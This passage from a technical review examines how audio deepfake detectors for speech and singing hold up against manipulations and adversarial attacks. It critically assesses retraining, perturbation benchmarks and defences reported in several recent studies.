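Before retraining, the detector classified nearly every stretched or pitch-shifted recording as fake, so an attacker could use these manipulations to discredit a real recording but not to disguise a fake. After retraining on all 17 manipulations, it classified 95% of the pitch-shifted real recordings as real. But retraining also made fakes easier to disguise with pitch-shifting, raising the share classified as real from 1% to 35%.

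Part of the accuracy gain may come from a shift in the detector's scores relative to its threshold. If the original detector gave all stretched recordings high scores but still ranked the fakes above the real ones, raising the threshold for stretched speech would have improved accuracy without retraining. Comparing the AUC for each manipulation before and after retraining would show how much better the detector had become at telling fake speech from real speech.

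### Training on nine manipulations instead of seventeen

Training on all 17 raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9%, with unaltered recordings included in the average as one condition. An attacker who could choose the manipulation for each recording would reduce accuracy to 80% or less, because pitch shifting alone reduces it to 80%.

The team then looked for a smaller training set. They kept a manipulation if training on it gave the best result against at least one test manipulation and gained at least five points there. Nine manipulations met both conditions, and training on them raised the average to 94.6%. Müller and colleagues conclude that this subset generalises to previously unseen attacks.

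The team used results on all 17 manipulations to choose the nine, so the eight it omitted were not fully unseen. For instance, it dropped pitch shifting because retraining on time stretching had already given accuracy a point higher on pitch-shifted recordings than retraining on pitch shifting itself. Good accuracy on those recordings was therefore to be expected.

Retraining on the smaller set gained an average of 4.2 points on the eight manipulations it left out, compared with 4.8 for the full set. Pitch shifting accounts for nearly three quarters of the smaller set's gain. Several of the other seven, such as reverb and equalisation, had done almost no harm before retraining.

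The clearest failure is low-pass filtering, which the team left out of the smaller set because it missed the five-point cut-off by 0.2 points. Retraining on the smaller set did not improve detection against it, while retraining on the full set improved it by 3.4 points. On MLAAD, the gains were 2.7 points with the smaller set and 11.1 with the full set.

### Searching for the worst combination

An attacker can also search for an effective sequence of ordinary manipulations. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) did this against the commercial detector of their employer, Resemble AI. They applied two or three manipulations in a row and discarded any result that changed the words or the speaker's voice too much, which left 4,847 of 17,405 candidates.

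The 100 most effective sequences all made real speech look fake. Artificial reverb followed by Opus compression raised the score of one real recording by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reverb alone accounted for 0.78 of that. Reverb had barely affected the detector in the retraining experiment, so a manipulation that looks harmless in one test can be very damaging with another detector or setting.

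The search used only eight recordings, four real and four fake, so it shows that weak points exist but not how common they are. Resemble AI adds the successful sequences to its training data and repeats the search. The paper does not report accuracy before and after this retraining, so it does not show whether retraining helps against other sequences.

### How much worse computed perturbations are

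The 2025 benchmark by Uddin and colleagues compares fixed manipulations with computed perturbations. It covers six detectors that read raw waveforms and six that read spectrograms. The team trained them on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, and tested them on all three plus ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

The table gives average equal error rates for the raw-waveform detectors. These detectors work well on unaltered recordings from ASVspoof 2019 but poorly on some of the other datasets, so the first column shows the effect of each attack more clearly.

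| Attack | ASVspoof 2019 | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Pitch shift | 16% | 43% |
| Median filter | 25% | 42% |
| Gaussian noise | 22% | 47% |
| FGSM | 40% | 62% |
| PGD | 80% | 87% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 20% | 49% |
| DeepFool | 16% | 39% |

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and steps across it. The last two figures in the right-hand column are averages calculated from the six detectors' individual error rates, because the published averages, 47% for both attacks, don't match those rates.

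Gaussian noise and PGD make the most useful comparison because they covered similar ranges of loudness. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.05, and PGD could change each sample by between 0.003 and 0.06. On ASVspoof 2019, noise roughly doubled the error rate, while PGD raised it eightfold.

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool could still be harmful despite their low equal error rates. Both attacks stop just past the detector's original threshold, where a fake may still look more suspicious than most real recordings. The equal error rate uses a new threshold for each attack, and that threshold would catch such a fake.

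The spectrogram results are hard to trust. The published average error rate rises from 19% without an attack to between 57% and 62% under the four computed attacks. But each detector has exactly the same scores on ASVspoof 5 under all four attacks, and one detector's results are almost identical to the average of all six. These figures need checking against the original outputs before anyone uses them to compare the two kinds of detector.

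The benchmark team also tested a defence by retraining two raw-waveform detectors and two spectrogram detectors on attacked recordings with randomly chosen attack settings. The average error rate under attack was then 28% for the raw-waveform pair and 18% for the spectrogram pair, close to their rates without attacks before retraining (24% and 17%). However, the team included every attack in training and combined the results for all attacks into one score. They call some test data unseen because it comes from datasets not used in training. They also don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations on the retrained detectors, so the figures may not reflect a direct attack on them.

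### Singing detectors the attacker has never accessed

*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "unseen" to describe the detector. The attacker has no access to the weights or outputs of the synthetic-singing detector, so they compute a waveform perturbation on substitute models and hope it will fool the detector too.

Many of these detectors start from a network pretrained on speech and adapt it to recognise fake singing. The attack, called MARS, uses features from both versions. Let b be the pretrained network's features and d the adapted detector's, each scaled to length 1. MARS tries to minimise

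$$-\,b(x+\delta)\cdot b(x) \;+\; \gamma\, d(x+\delta)\cdot d(x)$$

where γ balances the two terms. The first keeps the pretrained features close to those of the original recording, which helps to preserve the singing. The second moves the detector's features away from those that marked the recording as fake. Before each update, MARS makes a trial move that changes the pretrained features and computes the gradient from there. The aim is to avoid following a direction that works only on the substitute models.

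The team limited how much each sample could change and restricted the perturbation to parts of the spectrum where the song has enough energy to help hide it. Compared with earlier attacks, MARS raised the success rate by 13% on unfamiliar detectors with familiar kinds of data, by 10% on unfamiliar data and by 36% when the task changed too.

The experiment measures how well an attack transfers to new detectors, not how well a defence works against new attacks.

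### Training on the upper mel bands

In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test a defence in both senses of "unseen". During training, they run five steps of PGD on the log-mel spectrogram but change only the bands between about 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, where synthesisers tend to leave traces. The training loss is the sum of the losses on the clean and altered spectrograms. This method, which they call Mel-Band Adversarial Perturbation, is meant to stop the detector from depending on fragile high-frequency clues.

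The test on new synthesisers used fakes from commercial services that were absent from the training data. The method lowered the equal error rate from 1.19% to 0.91%. Perturbing all bands gave 1.15%, and perturbing only the lower bands gave 1.28%. With over 87,000 test recordings, the difference between 1.19% and 0.91% is unlikely to come from the choice of recordings, but the team reports no repeated training runs, so it could come from variation between runs.

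The band method lowered the error rate from 3.57% to 2.44% in tests with background noise and changes of speed and volume, none of which it uses in training. Training on those three distortions instead raised the error rate to 4.68%, which is surprising because training on a manipulation nearly always helped against that manipulation in the earlier grid. The settings used here may have been poor, so the comparison is a weak basis for preferring the band method to ordinary augmentation.

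The last test used computed perturbations to compare an undefended detector with the full system, which also includes a module that compresses each recording's features by a varying amount.

| Attack on the log-mel spectrogram | Undefended | Full system | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 0.53% | – |
| PGD, budget 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% | 68% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 15.85% | 5.24% | 68% |
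| PGD below 4,000 Hz only, budget 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% | 65% |

The attack below 4,000 Hz is the most informative because it changes only bands that the training attack did not change. The 65% reduction in its damage is good evidence that protection transfers from one part of the spectrogram to another. It is less clear that the band training caused this reduction, because Cui and colleagues didn't run these attacks on a detector that had only that training.

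The test attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The two PGD attacks used budgets of 0.002 and 0.005, while training used 0.01. If the budget applies after the usual scaling for Whisper, the speech network underlying the detector, 0.01 corresponds to about 0.4 dB per spectrogram cell. A stronger test would use at least the training budget and check the result with a query attack. All three attacks also changed the spectrogram directly, so the detector was not tested on perturbed waveforms.
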